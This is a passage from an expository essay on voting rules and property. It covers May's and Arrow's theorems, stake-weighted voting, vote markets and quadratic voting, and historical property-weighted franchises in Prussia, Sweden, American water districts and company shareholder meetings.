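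Buchanan was right that a market can work without a social ranking. But people who must decide whether to keep the existing distribution of wealth need some way to compare the results, and the market does not provide one.

The conditions in Arrow's theorem rule out a dictator, whose preferences always prevail, but they allow some people to have far more influence than others. A separate condition, anonymity, addresses this inequality by requiring that the outcome depend on which preferences people have and not on who has them. An equal vote meets this condition, because two voters can swap ballots without changing the result.

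When people own different amounts, a market's outcome depends on who holds which preferences. Suppose that the valley's large owner spends all 40 of his units on orchards and one small owner spends her sixth of a unit on vineyards. If they swap preferences but keep their property, the valley gets 40 units of vineyards and a sixth of a unit of orchards from these two, even though the same preferences are present as before.

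A defender of markets could reply that a market treats people alike if they have the same tastes and property. Hammond's definition of an economic agent's "type" supports this reading because it includes both what the agent likes and what it has to trade. Whether that is enough depends on whether owning property entitles people to influence, which is the question at issue.

### Intensity, minorities and exit

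One advantage of markets over majority voting is that people can show how strongly they want something. *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), points out that a majority vote gives the same weight to a passionate opponent of a measure and to someone who slightly favours it. Both could gain if the opponent could offer the other something in exchange. People make such exchanges all the time in a market, and each can spend most on what matters most to them.

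Denis speculates that this might even place markets outside Arrow's theorem, whose proof uses only the order of people's preferences. If one person offers £5 for an item and another offers £6, their bids contain more information than a ranking does. But he notes that the person who can afford only £5 might get more pleasure from the item.

Bids are a good measure of how strongly people want something when those people are equally rich, but when they aren't, bids also reflect wealth. With logarithmic utility, people who would gain equally from a field would give up the same fraction of their wealth for it, so the valley's large owner would bid 240 times as much as a small owner. Even if he would give up only 1% of his wealth for the field, he would bid more than twice a small owner's entire wealth.

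Markets also serve minorities that would lose a vote, like the wearers of an unpopular colour in Friedman's example of ties. Buchanan noted an exception for goods that are expensive to start producing, since too few other buyers may want them. The exception matters more for people with little money. The ninety small owners together have 15 units, so they could not pay for a project that cost 20 units even if they all wanted it, while the large owner could pay for it alone.

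A dissatisfied customer can also switch sellers without persuading others or waiting for an election, whereas a voter on the losing side usually has to live with the result. This option protects people only as well as their alternatives allow, so a tenant gains little from being free to move if one landlord owns every house in town. Nobody can switch away from a shared good such as the atmosphere, and markets provide too little of such goods because each buyer pays the full cost of a contribution but receives only a small part of its benefit.

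## Voting as a way of combining preferences

The valley's owners must make one decision about the dam, so they need a procedure for combining their hundred opinions. The usual procedure is to give everyone one vote and do what the majority wants. In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only procedure for choosing between two options that meets three conditions.

### May's theorem

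The conditions, as Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, presents them, are roughly these.

1. Anonymity, the condition that markets fail when people own different amounts: if two people swap ballots, the result stays the same.
2. Neutrality: the procedure treats the two options alike. If everyone reversed their vote, the result would reverse too. A rule that requires a two-thirds majority for change fails this condition, because it favours the existing state of affairs.
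3. Positive responsiveness: if an option wins or ties and somebody then moves towards it, it wins outright.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose the dam won with 40 people in favour and 60 against. By neutrality, it would lose with 60 in favour and 40 against. But the only difference in the second vote is that 20 people have switched to supporting the dam, so by positive responsiveness the dam should still win. The same contradiction arises whenever the smaller side wins or ties, so the larger side must always win. If the sides are equal, neutrality requires a tie.

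Counting votes by holdings breaks the first condition. If the large owner and three middle owners vote for the dam and everyone else votes against it, the dam wins by 55 units to 45. If the large owner swaps ballots with one of the small owners, the dam loses with about 15 units in favour, even though 4 people are still for it and 96 against. Property-weighted voting meets the other two conditions as long as everybody owns something. If some voters own nothing, positive responsiveness fails as well, because those voters cannot break a tie.

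May wrote that "a more usual label" for anonymity was equality. In *Equitable Voting Rules* (2021), Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues quote this remark and argue that the two ideas differ. They call a rule equitable if every voter has the same role. This means that, for any two voters, some rearrangement of the whole electorate puts one in the other's place without changing the result, however people vote. Their example has nine voters in three counties of three. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the representatives then decide by majority. This rule is equitable because no voter has a special position, but it isn't anonymous, because two voters in different counties can change the result by swapping ballots.

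The weaker condition allows many rules besides majority rule. Bartholdi and colleagues show that under some equitable rules, a group of about twice the square root of the population can decide an election if its members agree. No group smaller than the square root, which is nearly 12,000 people in an electorate of 140 million, can do so under any equitable rule. Counting votes by holdings fails even this weaker condition, because every voter has the same Banzhaf index under an equitable rule, and in the valley the large owner's index is far higher than anyone else's.

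May's theorem assumes anonymity, the condition that it does not matter who cast which ballot, so it does not prove that people should have equal votes. Someone who thinks owners deserve more votes can accept the proof and reject that condition. They then need a reason why it matters who cast which ballot, and the most common reason is that owners have more to lose.

### Three or more options

May's theorem covers only two options. With three, majorities can contradict each other. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, give an example in which three voters each put a dollar value on options A, B and C.

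| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | $50 | $20 | $0 |
| Second voter | $0 | $60 | $20 |
| Third voter | $40 | $0 | $50 |

Suppose first that the voters reveal only their rankings. The first and third voters prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. The first and second prefer B to C, so B beats C. The second and third prefer C to A, so C beats A. Whichever option the group picks, a majority would prefer another. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied such votes.

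Cycles do not always occur. Osborne reports that one option beats each of the others in at least 91% of all logically possible combinations of strict rankings of three options. With eight options, the figure falls to about 58%. Real preferences are usually more orderly than a random combination. For example, if people are choosing a tax rate and everyone prefers rates closer to their own favourite, the median favourite beats every other rate.

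Votes about who gets what are much less orderly. Suppose three people divide 99 units by majority vote, and each wants as much as possible. An equal division gives them 33 each. The first two prefer a division of 50, 49 and 0. The first and third then prefer 69, 0 and 30, and after that the second and third prefer to go back to 33 each. (This example is the author's.) Weighting the votes by property may not help. If the three voters hold 40, 35 and 25 units, any two can still outvote the third, and the same cycle occurs. A society that fixes everyone's share in advance avoids this problem because it doesn't vote on the shares.

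Arrow's theorem shows that the difficulty extends beyond majority rule. The theorem applies to any procedure that turns every combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a single consistent ranking for society, provided the procedure also meets two conditions.

1. If everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher.
2. Society's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

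Then the procedure must be a dictatorship: there is one person whose strict preferences society always follows.

The theorem applies equally to votes counted by person and votes counted by property, so it is no reason to prefer either. If one owner holds 51 of the valley's 100 units, counting votes by property produces no cycles, but only because his ranking decides every vote.

A group can avoid the theorem's conclusion by using more information than rankings. Tideman and Tullock add up the dollar values in each column of the table and get 90 for A, 80 for B and 70 for C. A wins, and there can be no cycle, because numbers always have a consistent order. But by using dollars, they take the existing distribution of wealth as given.

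### What equal votes leave out

Buchanan and Tullock pointed out that equal votes don't reflect how much people care. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) illustrates this with three voters. Maud would pay 10 to get option M and Mary would pay 12, while Eve would pay 30 to get option E. M wins by two votes to one, although it is worth a total of 22 to its supporters and E is worth 30 to Eve. If the three are equally wealthy, so that these amounts measure well-being, the majority has chosen the worse option.

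Under majority rule, 51 people who each gain almost nothing can impose a loss of any size on the other 49. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) suggest that such losses occur in real votes, because minorities sometimes have much more at stake than majorities. They mention wheelchair ramps, which matter most to the people who rely on them, and public transport, which matters most to people who cannot afford a car. They show that a voting rule can limit the loss if it uses at least approximate information about people's stakes.

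A person's stake in a decision is how much it changes their well-being. When people on both sides have about equal stakes, majority rule does well because the larger side also has more total well-being at stake. The argument for unequal votes applies when stakes differ.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose replacing equal power with this principle: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." They support it with a theorem whose simplest version, for two options, has a two-line proof. If each person has votes equal to their stake and votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the larger total well-being wins.

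1. The votes for an option add up to the total gain of those who are better off with it, and the votes against add up to the total loss of those who are worse off.
2. The option therefore wins exactly when the gains exceed the losses, which is to say when total well-being is higher with it than without it.

This also removes cycles. Suppose the dollar values in the table measure well-being. Between A and B, the first voter has a stake of 30, the second 60 and the third 40, so A wins 70 to 60. Between B and C, B wins 60 to 50. Between A and C, A wins 50 to 30, so there is no cycle. The second voter has 60 votes in the first contest, 40 in the second and 20 in the third, because the theorem requires a separate set of weights for each pair of options.

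Brighouse and Fleurbaey state the theorem more generally. Before adding up well-being, a society may apply a formula that gives extra importance to gains for the badly off. If it measures stakes with the same formula, the weighted vote picks the best option by that standard.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that someone who knew everyone's stakes could still need a vote to find the right decision, because knowing the size of a person's interest doesn't reveal which outcome they want. A government may know that people who live by the river will be affected most by the dam without knowing whether they want it.

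They also think the principle explains much of what democracies already do. No one else has much of a stake in what a person believes or where they live, so individuals decide these things for themselves. A town's residents have the largest stake in its parks, so the town decides about them and the rest of the country has no vote. On this view, equal votes are right for national elections because these cover so many questions that citizens' stakes are roughly equal.

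The principle is about interests, so neither strong feelings nor expertise alone entitles a person to more votes. The philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people several votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this because knowing more about a subject does not give anyone a right to represent other people's interests. Experts can still persuade voters. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider influence through threats and bribes illegitimate power, and think societies should eliminate or counteract it as far as possible.

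Voting weight differs from voting power, as the valley's Banzhaf indices show. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge this and say that weights, rather than power, should match stakes, since the theorem is about weights. They add that the difference matters little in large electorates. That is true when no voter has a large fraction of the votes, but not in an electorate of millions where one person has 40% of the votes.

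Fleurbaey and Lojkine (2025), in *Optimal enfranchisement*, study who should be allowed to vote when a society can only give people a vote or withhold it. If nothing distinguishes people's likely opinions in advance, restricting the vote to those with the highest stakes is best, and this group should be smaller when stakes are more concentrated. But if everyone independently favours a proposal with the same probability, other than one half, there is also a reason to include more people, because a larger group is more likely to reach the right decision.

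### Do owners have more at stake?

Defenders of property qualifications have often argued that owners should have more votes because they have more to lose. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that the old rules excluding people without property rested partly on the idea that political decisions concerned only taxpayers. Under the theorem, whether the defenders' argument holds depends on how quickly the returns to wealth diminish and on what the vote is about.

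The following derivation is the author's own. As in the calculation of Negishi weights, one more unit of wealth adds 1/*w*^*η* to the well-being of a person with wealth *w*, so *η* measures how fast returns diminish.

The owners' argument is strongest for a policy that changes everybody's wealth by the same percentage. A decision about flood defences might do this if a flood would destroy a tenth of everyone's property. People may disagree about whether a policy will raise or lower their wealth, but the size of their stakes is what matters here.

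1. If *η* is not 1, a person with wealth *w* has well-being *w*^(1−*η*)/(1−*η*), apart from a constant.
2. If the policy multiplies everyone's wealth by *k*, this person's well-being changes by *w*^(1−*η*) × (*k*^(1−*η*) − 1)/(1−*η*).
3. Everything after the multiplication sign is the same for everyone, so stakes are proportional to *w*^(1−*η*).
4. If *η* is 1, well-being is log *w*, and it changes by log *k* for everyone, rich or poor.

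Voting weights that match these stakes follow Bénabou's formula, *w* to the power *a*, with *a* = 1 − *η*. In the valley, these weights would be as follows.

| Value of *η* | Large owner's votes for each vote of a small owner | The large owner | Nine middle owners | Ninety small owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (returns do not diminish) | 240 | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 10% | 32% | 58% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 1 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
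| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

With *η* = 0, the result is one dollar, one vote. This assumes that an extra unit of wealth does as much good for the richest person as for the poorest, which few people believe. With logarithmic utility, everyone should have the same number of votes, because the large owner has 240 times as much money to lose but each unit matters 1/240 as much to him. If the value of extra wealth diminishes faster than that, the poor should have more votes than the rich.

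The property-weighted rule would match people's stakes at any *η* if stakes were measured in money, because a 10% loss costs each person a tenth of what they own. But adding up money is the same as adding up each person's well-being multiplied by their Negishi weight, so it assumes that richer people's well-being counts for more.

Other policies don't change everyone's wealth by the same percentage. If a policy gives or costs everyone the same small sum, each person's stake is proportional to 1/*w*^*η*, so poorer people have more at stake whenever returns to wealth diminish at all. With logarithmic utility, a small owner has 240 times as much at stake as the large owner when the valley decides whether to introduce a flat fee. When a decision affects people's health, safety or freedom, their stakes may have little to do with wealth.

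Weighting votes by stake can go against the owners even when the vote is about taking their property, where their argument might seem strongest. Suppose the valley votes on whether to divide everything equally, leaving each person with one unit, and ignore any effect on how much people produce. With logarithmic utility, the large owner has the largest stake of anyone, but it is only about twice a small owner's, since he would fall from 40 units to 1 and a small owner would rise from a sixth of a unit to 1. Votes weighted by stake would favour division by about 161 to 18.

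If returns did not diminish, the vote would be a tie, because the large and middle owners would lose 75 units and the small owners would gain 75. A property-weighted vote would reject the division by 85 to 15, so it gives the wrong result even under the assumption about well-being that suits it best. It counts everything people own, including what the proposal would let them keep, and it gives small owners very few votes, although they stand to gain much more than they now own.

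Shareholder meetings are a better case for weighting votes by property, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention them as an existing use of their principle. A company's decision raises or lowers the value of each share by the same amount. If shareholders are about equally rich and their shares are a small part of their wealth, someone with a hundred shares has about a hundred times as much at stake as someone with one. This argument requires that decisions affect people mainly through the property that determines their votes, so it does not apply to a government that also decides on schools, policing and war.

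Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not recommend extra votes for the poor in unequal societies. They say this would not obviously be a good remedy, and that a society without poverty would need it much less. A society would also have to choose a value of *η*, or some other way of measuring stakes, and whoever chose it would largely determine who had the votes. With equal votes, a society at least does not have to agree on how to measure stakes.

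### Buying and selling votes

If officials cannot measure stakes, perhaps voters can reveal them by trading votes. Eve could pay Maud and Mary 13 each for their votes. Each would receive more than M was worth to her, and Eve would pay 26 for an option worth 30 to her.

Casella and colleagues analyzed a competitive market in which voters trade votes before a majority vote. Votes are unusual goods because they are worthless unless they change the result. If Eve buys Maud's vote, she holds two of the three votes, and Mary's is worth nothing. In general no price balances supply and demand exactly, so the researchers looked for a price at which the two are equal on average.

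They found such an equilibrium, in which everyone offers to sell their votes except the two voters who care most about the outcome. Those two usually each try to buy just enough votes for a majority. Nobody tries to buy fewer, since a minority of the votes is useless when someone else has the rest. Whenever votes are traded, one person ends up with a majority and decides alone.

In a market for votes, one person who cares a great deal about the result ends up deciding it. The market can therefore do better than majority rule in a small group where one voter cares much more than the others, but it does worse in a large enough group. Suppose that about a hundred people are each equally likely to favour either of two options. If one person chosen at random decides, each person gets their way about 50.5% of the time, compared with about 54% under equal votes. The author calculates from Casella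 and colleagues' formulas that a market among 101 voters can do better than majority rule only if the keenest voter cares more than eight times as much as the average voter.

The researchers also ran these markets in a laboratory. Participants paid more for votes than the theory predicted, although prices fell as they gained experience. At first, dictatorship was less common than predicted, but rose to 80% in the later rounds of small markets. The overall gains and losses were very close to those the theory predicted.

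*Democracy undone. Systematic minority advantage in competitive vote markets* (2014) presents a related model in which the sizes of the majority and minority are known. Only the voter who cares most about the outcome on each side buys votes, and each tries to buy a majority of the votes. As the electorate grows, the minority's chance of winning approaches one half, however small the minority is.

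These results hold even if nobody is rich. Differences in wealth make matters worse, because a market measures how much voters care by how much they will pay. Even if the dam mattered equally to the well-being of everyone in the valley, the large owner would outbid the small owners for votes, and the two people competing to decide for everybody would be two of the richest.

Tideman and Tullock describe a different way of using money, which avoids dictatorship. Voters state how much each option is worth to them, and the option with the highest total wins. A voter who changes the result pays the net loss this causes the others. If the choice is only between A and B from the table, A wins by $70 to $60. Without the first voter, B would have won by $60 to $40, so that voter pays $20. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because a voter who changes the result that way pays more than the result is worth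 to them.

This procedure gives people a reason to be honest, but the numbers they honestly report are in dollars. For a policy that would raise or lower everyone's wealth by 1%, each person would state 1% of what they own, and the sum would be a property-weighted vote. (This calculation is the author's.)

### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, people buy votes, and *v* votes cost *v*², so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Each extra vote costs more than the one before, which makes it expensive for one person to buy a majority. *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) shows that, under certain assumptions, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care about the outcome.

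The reasoning goes like this. Suppose that getting their way is worth *V* to a person, and that everyone thinks one more vote has the same small chance *q* of changing the result. An extra vote is then worth *qV*. For someone who already has *v* votes, a little more voting costs 2*v* per vote, since 2*v* is the slope of *v*². The person keeps buying until the two are equal:

2*v* = *qV*, so *v* = *qV*/2.

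A person who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes. Maud, Mary and Eve would buy votes in the ratio 10 to 12 to 30, and E would win. If *V* measures well-being, the result is the same as in a vote weighted by stakes, but no outsider has to measure the stakes.

If *v* votes cost *v* to the power *c*, the number of votes a person buys is proportional to *V* to the power 1/(*c* − 1), where *V* is how much the person cares about the outcome. Votes are therefore proportional to *V* itself only when *c* = 2. With *c* = 1.1, a person who cares twice as much buys about a thousand times as many votes. As *c* approaches 1, the person who cares most decides the outcome alone, as in an ordinary market for votes. As *c* becomes very large, everyone buys one vote, as in an equal election. Lalley and Weyl describe quadratic voting as the best point between these extremes.

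Lalley and Weyl do not expect voters to agree exactly on the chance that a vote will change the result. In related work, they found that when voters behave strategically, the loss compared with the best outcome shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*N* as the number of voters *N* grows. In laboratory experiments, people's votes were roughly proportional to how much they cared, with some noise. But Lalley and Weyl considered the use of quadratic voting in high-stakes politics speculative, and advised against it without more experience on a smaller scale.

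Whether the procedure gives the wealthy more influence depends on what people pay with. Lalley and Weyl note that using real money in collective decisions may be unjust when wealth is unequal. The author's own calculation shows how much more influence the wealthy would have in that case.

1. Let *s* be a person's stake in well-being. The most they would pay to get their way is about *s* divided by the well-being they get from one more unit of money, as long as the payment is small compared with their wealth.
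2. With logarithmic utility, one more unit of money adds 1/*w* to well-being, so *V* = *sw*.
3. The person therefore buys *v* = *qsw*/2 votes.

Among people who care equally, votes are proportional to wealth. Quadratic voting with money is then one dollar, one vote.

The large owner buys 240 times as many votes as a small owner and pays 57,600 times as much, because money matters so little to him that he spends a larger fraction of his wealth. If everyone spent the same fraction, the square in the price would reduce the advantage of wealth, and he would have about 15 times as many votes.

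Lalley and Weyl instead propose "voice credits", an artificial currency that people can spend only on votes. If everyone gets the same number and divides them among many decisions, wealth no longer affects how many votes a person can buy. Suppose that a person has 25 credits to spend on two decisions, with stakes of 3 and 4, and an equal chance of affecting each. Whatever the person's wealth, the best choice is to cast 3 votes on the first and 4 on the second, which uses 3² + 4² = 25 credits.

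Equal credits also prevent votes from reflecting how much a person has at stake overall. A person with stakes of 30 and 40 would cast 3 and 4 votes, the same as a person with stakes of 3 and 4, although both decisions matter ten times as much to the first person. (The author calculated both examples.) Credits show which decisions matter most to a person, but not whether they matter more to that person than to somebody else. People with more at stake in every decision get no extra influence, whether they are rich or poor.

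In *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making*, Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl argue that this limit is unavoidable, because without money there is generally no way to get people to reveal the absolute size of their stakes. They propose a standard of equal power that does not need this information. Power is equal when each person's participation causes the same loss of well-being to everyone else combined. They scale each person's well-being so that a little more power would be worth the same to everyone. For the kind of preferences they study, people can then influence decisions through a form of quadratic voting in which votes take more voting credits on questions that matter more to others.

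Even when everyone has equal credits, quadratic voting favours groups that coordinate over people who vote independently. The same number of credits yields more votes when more people share the spending. One person who spends 100 credits gets 10 votes, but ten people who spend 10 credits each get about 32 in total. This advantage is the main worry in Overcoming Bias' *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, which also favours giving everyone the same number of points to spend across elections. If ballots are not secret, a wealthy person could exploit this by paying many others to spend a few credits each on his side.

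Philosophers who object to vote trading have mostly discussed direct sales of votes for money, as *Impartiality and Democracy* points out, while economists have moved on to studying credits. One of the philosophers' objections is that trading votes leaves the poor with even less political influence. Credits avoid this problem only if people cannot exchange them for money. If they can, a small owner who needs food has a reason to sell, a large owner can afford to buy, and wealth again determines how many votes each has.

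## What happened where votes were weighted by property

Several governments have given richer people more votes than poorer ones, and most companies still give more votes to shareholders who own more shares. These cases show how owners used their extra votes. They are better guides to a whole society when members could not easily leave, had no common aim, and many of the people who had to obey had no vote.

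### Prussia's three-class franchise

From the middle of the nineteenth century until the First World War, Prussians elected the lower house of their parliament under a system that gave more voting weight to people who paid more tax. *The Political Economy of the Prussian Three-Class Franchise* (Becker and Hornung, 2020) describes how it worked.

1. Each municipality ranked its voters by how much they paid in direct taxes. The voters were men aged 24 or older who had paid taxes the year before.
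2. Starting from the top, officials put voters in the first class until that class accounted for a third of the tax revenue. The next third of the revenue made up the second class, and everyone else was in the third.
3. Each class chose the same number of delegates, and its members voted in public.
4. The delegates from all over a constituency met and elected between one and three members of parliament.

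On average, fewer than 5% of voters were in the first class, and each of them had about 17.5 times as many votes as a third-class voter. The industrialist Alfred Krupp was the only first-class voter in his ward, so he chose a third of its delegates by himself. If the valley of a hundred owners used this system and taxed people in proportion to their holdings, the large owner would also be alone in the first class. Six middle owners would make up the second, and the other three would join the ninety small owners in the third. Seven people would then choose two-thirds of the delegates. (This calculation is the author's.)

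A voter's class depended on how much tax his neighbours paid. In one ward in 1861, three men each paid 270 thalers, more than anyone else. Two of them made up the first class. The third shared the second class with ten others, so he had less than a fifth as much say as either of the other two. In 1903 the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, had to vote in the third class because his official residence was in the ward with the highest tax base in Berlin.

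Historians have usually described the system as a stronghold of the Junkers, Prussia's conservative landed nobility. Becker and Hornung tested this view with all 329 parliamentary votes between 1867 and 1903 for which the minutes list how each deputy voted. They used a statistical method that places deputies close together if they often voted the same way, which produced one scale from liberal to conservative and another from secular to religious. They then compared deputies' positions with the inequality of votes in their constituencies, measured by a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything.

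Deputies from constituencies with more unequal votes were more liberal. Moving from a constituency at the 10th percentile of vote inequality to one at the 90th was associated with a shift of about 20% towards the liberal end of the scale. The link remained when the researchers controlled for industry, urbanisation, religion and literacy, and when they compared deputies of the same party. They expected no such link on the secular–religious scale, because the conflict between Protestants and Catholics cut across classes, and they found none.

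Liberals at this time mostly wanted low taxes and free markets. In five votes that Becker and Hornung examined closely, the liberal side opposed school fees and the nationalisation of the railways. It supported local control over appointments, tax relief on dividends, and a canal that landowners feared would bring in cheap American grain. They estimate that somewhat greater vote inequality would have changed two of the results in the liberals' favour.

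Becker and Hornung attribute the link between unequal votes and liberal deputies to industry. They argue that it had made some taxpayers much richer, and that these industrialists pushed landowners out of the top voting classes and helped elect deputies who served their interests. The link was stronger where more of the firms were large. Where a few people owned most of the land, deputies were more conservative, as historians had thought. Industrialists and landowners also used parliament against each other. Becker and Hornung cite earlier research which found that an 1891 income tax that fell mainly on industrialists had more support among deputies from areas with concentrated landownership.

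The study compares constituencies that all used the same system, so it cannot show what equal votes would have changed. The Reichstag, the parliament of the German Empire, allows a rough comparison because men elected it with equal votes. The Social Democrats had seats there from 1871 but won none in the Prussian parliament until 1908. The wealthy disagreed about railways and grain, but until then the party that wanted to redistribute their wealth had no Prussian deputies. Poorer voters also had less reason to take part. In the regions with turnout figures, 57% of the first class and 24% of the third voted in the first stage. Those who voted had to do so in public, often in front of their employer.

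Prussia is more like a whole society than any of the other cases here. Its parliament decided on schools, taxes, railways and policing, and its people had no common aim comparable to a company's profit. Women, and men who paid no tax, had to obey its laws without a vote, and those who disliked the laws could escape them only by moving away. People who gained from the system could also protect it. Deputies from areas with a concentrated landed elite blocked several attempts to introduce equal votes.

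### Swedish local government

*The causal effect of political power on the provision of public education* (Lindgren, Pettersson-Lidbom and Tyrefors, 2021) describes a more extreme rule in Sweden's rural municipalities. Until 1862, effectively only landowners could vote at the meetings that ran these municipalities. Parliament then extended the vote to other local taxpayers, including companies, and a year later gave them votes in proportion to taxable income, with no upper limit.

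A single taxpayer held a majority of the votes in 54 of about 2,400 municipalities in 1871, and in 44 in 1892. In 1900 one company had 87,974 votes in its municipality, while taxpayers had about 50 on average.

A voter with much less than half the votes could often get their way, because fewer than ten people came to many of the meetings. Andersson and Berger (2016), in *Elites and the Expansion of Education in 19th-century Sweden*, follow earlier research in treating 10% of the votes as enough for considerable influence. In more than half of the municipalities, one voter had more than 10%.

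Parliament passed the rule unanimously. Lindgren and colleagues quote one historian's explanation that companies were then so few and small that nobody could foresee what industrialisation would do. In 1872 industrialists and other non-farm taxpayers had a majority of the votes in 206 municipalities, about 9% of the total. By 1909 they had a majority in 781, about a third.

Lindgren and colleagues used this shift to study how political power affected spending on schools. Landowners relied on child labour and tended to oppose such spending, while industrialists wanted educated workers. But votes depended on income, so industrialists had more votes in municipalities where industry earned more, and those municipalities might have spent more on schools for that reason alone. The researchers therefore looked at what happened when non-farm taxpayers gained a majority. Higher incomes should affect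 spending gradually, with no jump at 50%, whereas control of a meeting depends on having more than half the votes.

Lindgren and colleagues found that school spending hardly varied with the non-farm share of the votes as long as landowners had the majority, but rose steadily with that share once it passed 50%. They think landow ​ners in the majority paid only for what the state required. When they used the data to estimate where the change occurred, they got values between 47% and 52%. They combined this approach with an analysis of spending over time and found that, after four years, spending was 90–120% higher where non-farm taxpayers held all the votes than where landowners had the majority.

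Spending rose steadily, without a jump, as non-farm taxpayers' share of votes increased above 50%. This is a little surprising, because in the valley an owner with 51 units has as much control as one with 100. But Sweden's non-farm taxpayers were a group, not a single owner, and a narrow majority on the electoral roll did not guarantee them a majority of the votes at a meeting.

Andersson and Berger reached a more favourable conclusion about powerful landowners. They compared 1,150 municipalities in the early 1870s and found that those where one voter had more than 10% of the votes spent 43% more per taxpayer on schools. The difference shrank but remained after they allowed for income and land value. Municipalities where more people had votes typically spent less. Their later study of over 2,000 municipalities, *Elites and the expansion of education in nineteenth‐century Sweden* (2019), found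 higher spending even where one landowner held a majority of the votes. Some large landowners had humanitarian motives, and others hoped that schools would keep the rural poor under control.

Lindgren and colleagues object that the comparison covers only one year. Their own study follows the same municipalities from 1881 to 1909, so it better separates the effect of votes from other differences between places. But it is mainly about which group held power, and it found no sign that the concentration of landownership mattered. Both teams' results count against the simple expectation that municipalities spend less on public schools when votes are more unequal.

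Research on other policies is less favourable to landowners. Tyrefors, Lindgren and Pettersson-Lidbom (2017), in *Political Power, Resistance to Technological Change and Economic Development*, found that places invested more in railways and industrialised faster when votes moved from landowners to industrialists. Lindgren, Pettersson-Lidbom and Tyrefors (2021), in *The Causal Effect of Transport Infrastructure*, estimate that access to a railway raised non-farm income by about 120% after 30 years, although this is the effect of the railway and not of the votes. Tyrefors and colleagues (2017) also found more coercion of workers and less investment in labour-saving technology where landowners had more power. Some of these differences lasted after Sweden introduced universal suffrage in 1919.

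Only about a tenth of the rural population had a vote in these decisions, although the other nine-tenths include children. Farm servants signed on for a year at a time, and the law let masters beat them or send the police to fetch them if they did not turn up for work. Until 1885 it was illegal for landless people in the countryside to be unemployed, and the rules on poor relief made it hard for them to move elsewhere.

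Industrialists gained control of many Swedish municipalities because they became richer relative to landowners. The most encouraging Swedish results come from power passing to a new group in this way. That could not happen in a future that preserved resource shares, because votes weighted by wealth would stay with the same owners and their heirs.

### American water districts

American governments normally have to give people equal votes. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the Supreme Court applied "one person, one vote" to state legislatures. The Court made an important exception in *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973), a case about a public district that stored and distributed water for farming in California. Only landowners could elect the district's directors. They had one vote for every $100 of their land's assessed value, according to the lower court's opinion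 on vLex. The district had 77 residents, and four corporations farmed 85% of the land, according to LexPlug's *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District*.

Landowners, a tenant and other residents sued, and the Court ruled against them. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Water District* (1973), the Court reasoned that the district's work concerned land more than people, that landowners paid for this work in proportion to the value of their land, and that the district had none of the normal powers of a government. The Court in effect accepted the argument that votes should reflect stakes, and used land to measure those stakes.

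Justice William O. Douglas dissented, joined by two other justices. He pointed out that one company, J. G. Boswell, had enough votes to choose a majority of the directors, and that the district had not held an election since 1947. During a flood in 1969, the directors could have diverted water into a lake bed where Boswell leased farmland, but they voted six to four to put the proposal aside. One of the people who sued had no vote and lived in a house about fifteen feet below the flood's highest level. Although the district dealt only with water, he had a large stake in its decisions that did not depend on owning land.

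In *Ball v. James* (1981), the Court voted five to four to extend the exception. The Salt River district in Arizona gave landowners votes according to their acreage. It delivered water but also sold electricity to hundreds of thousands of people, including many in Phoenix. Residents who owned no land, or less than an acre, argued that they should have an equal vote.

Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the majority, replied that the district could not make general laws and did not run schools, streets or health services. He compared the people who bought its electricity to the customers of a business. Justice Byron White, writing for the four dissenters, thought the electricity business was too large and affected too many people for the Court to treat it as a sideline to supplying water.

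The majority's reasons in both cases would not apply to a national government, which makes general laws and runs services for everyone. The districts also belonged to states where adults had equal votes. If enough Californians had objected to how the Tulare district chose its directors, they could have elected legislators to change it. People would not have this remedy if the whole society weighted votes by property.

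### Company shareholders

Counting votes by property is much less controversial in companies, where each share usually carries one vote. In the early nineteenth century, though, shareholders often had one vote each, however many shares they owned. In *Voting in corporations*, Miller (2021) offers two arguments for the modern rule, each based on a condition he thinks shareholder votes should meet.

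One condition, which he calls reallocation invariance, is that the result of a vote should stay the same if shareholders who agree on the question move shares among themselves. Otherwise people could gain votes by disguising who owns what. The British Parliament, already worried about this in 1767, barred shareholders from voting until they had held their shares for six months.

Suppose that the valley is a company and that its owners have votes equal to the square root of their holdings, a rule that some economists have proposed for shareholders. The large owner then has about 6.3 votes. If he puts each of his 40 units into a separate company, those companies have 40 votes between them. When votes grow faster than holdings, owners gain by combining instead. If votes equal the square of holdings, the large owner has 1,600 and the nine middle owners have 225 between them. But if the nine put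 their 45 units into one holding company, it has 2,025 votes and can outvote everyone else. (The author calculated both examples.)

Miller proves that a rule meets this condition if and only if the result depends solely on the fraction of shares that supporters hold and the fraction that opponents hold.

1. If people who agree move shares among themselves, neither fraction changes. A rule that looks only at the fractions therefore gives the same result.
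2. Conversely, suppose that a rule meets the condition. All the supporters could hand their shares to one supporter, all the opponents to one opponent, and all the indifferent shareholders to one of their number, without changing the result.
3. Any vote is then equivalent to one with at most three shareholders. Their names cannot matter, because each could hand everything to somebody else with the same opinion.
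4. The only thing left that can affect the result is how many shares each of the three holds.

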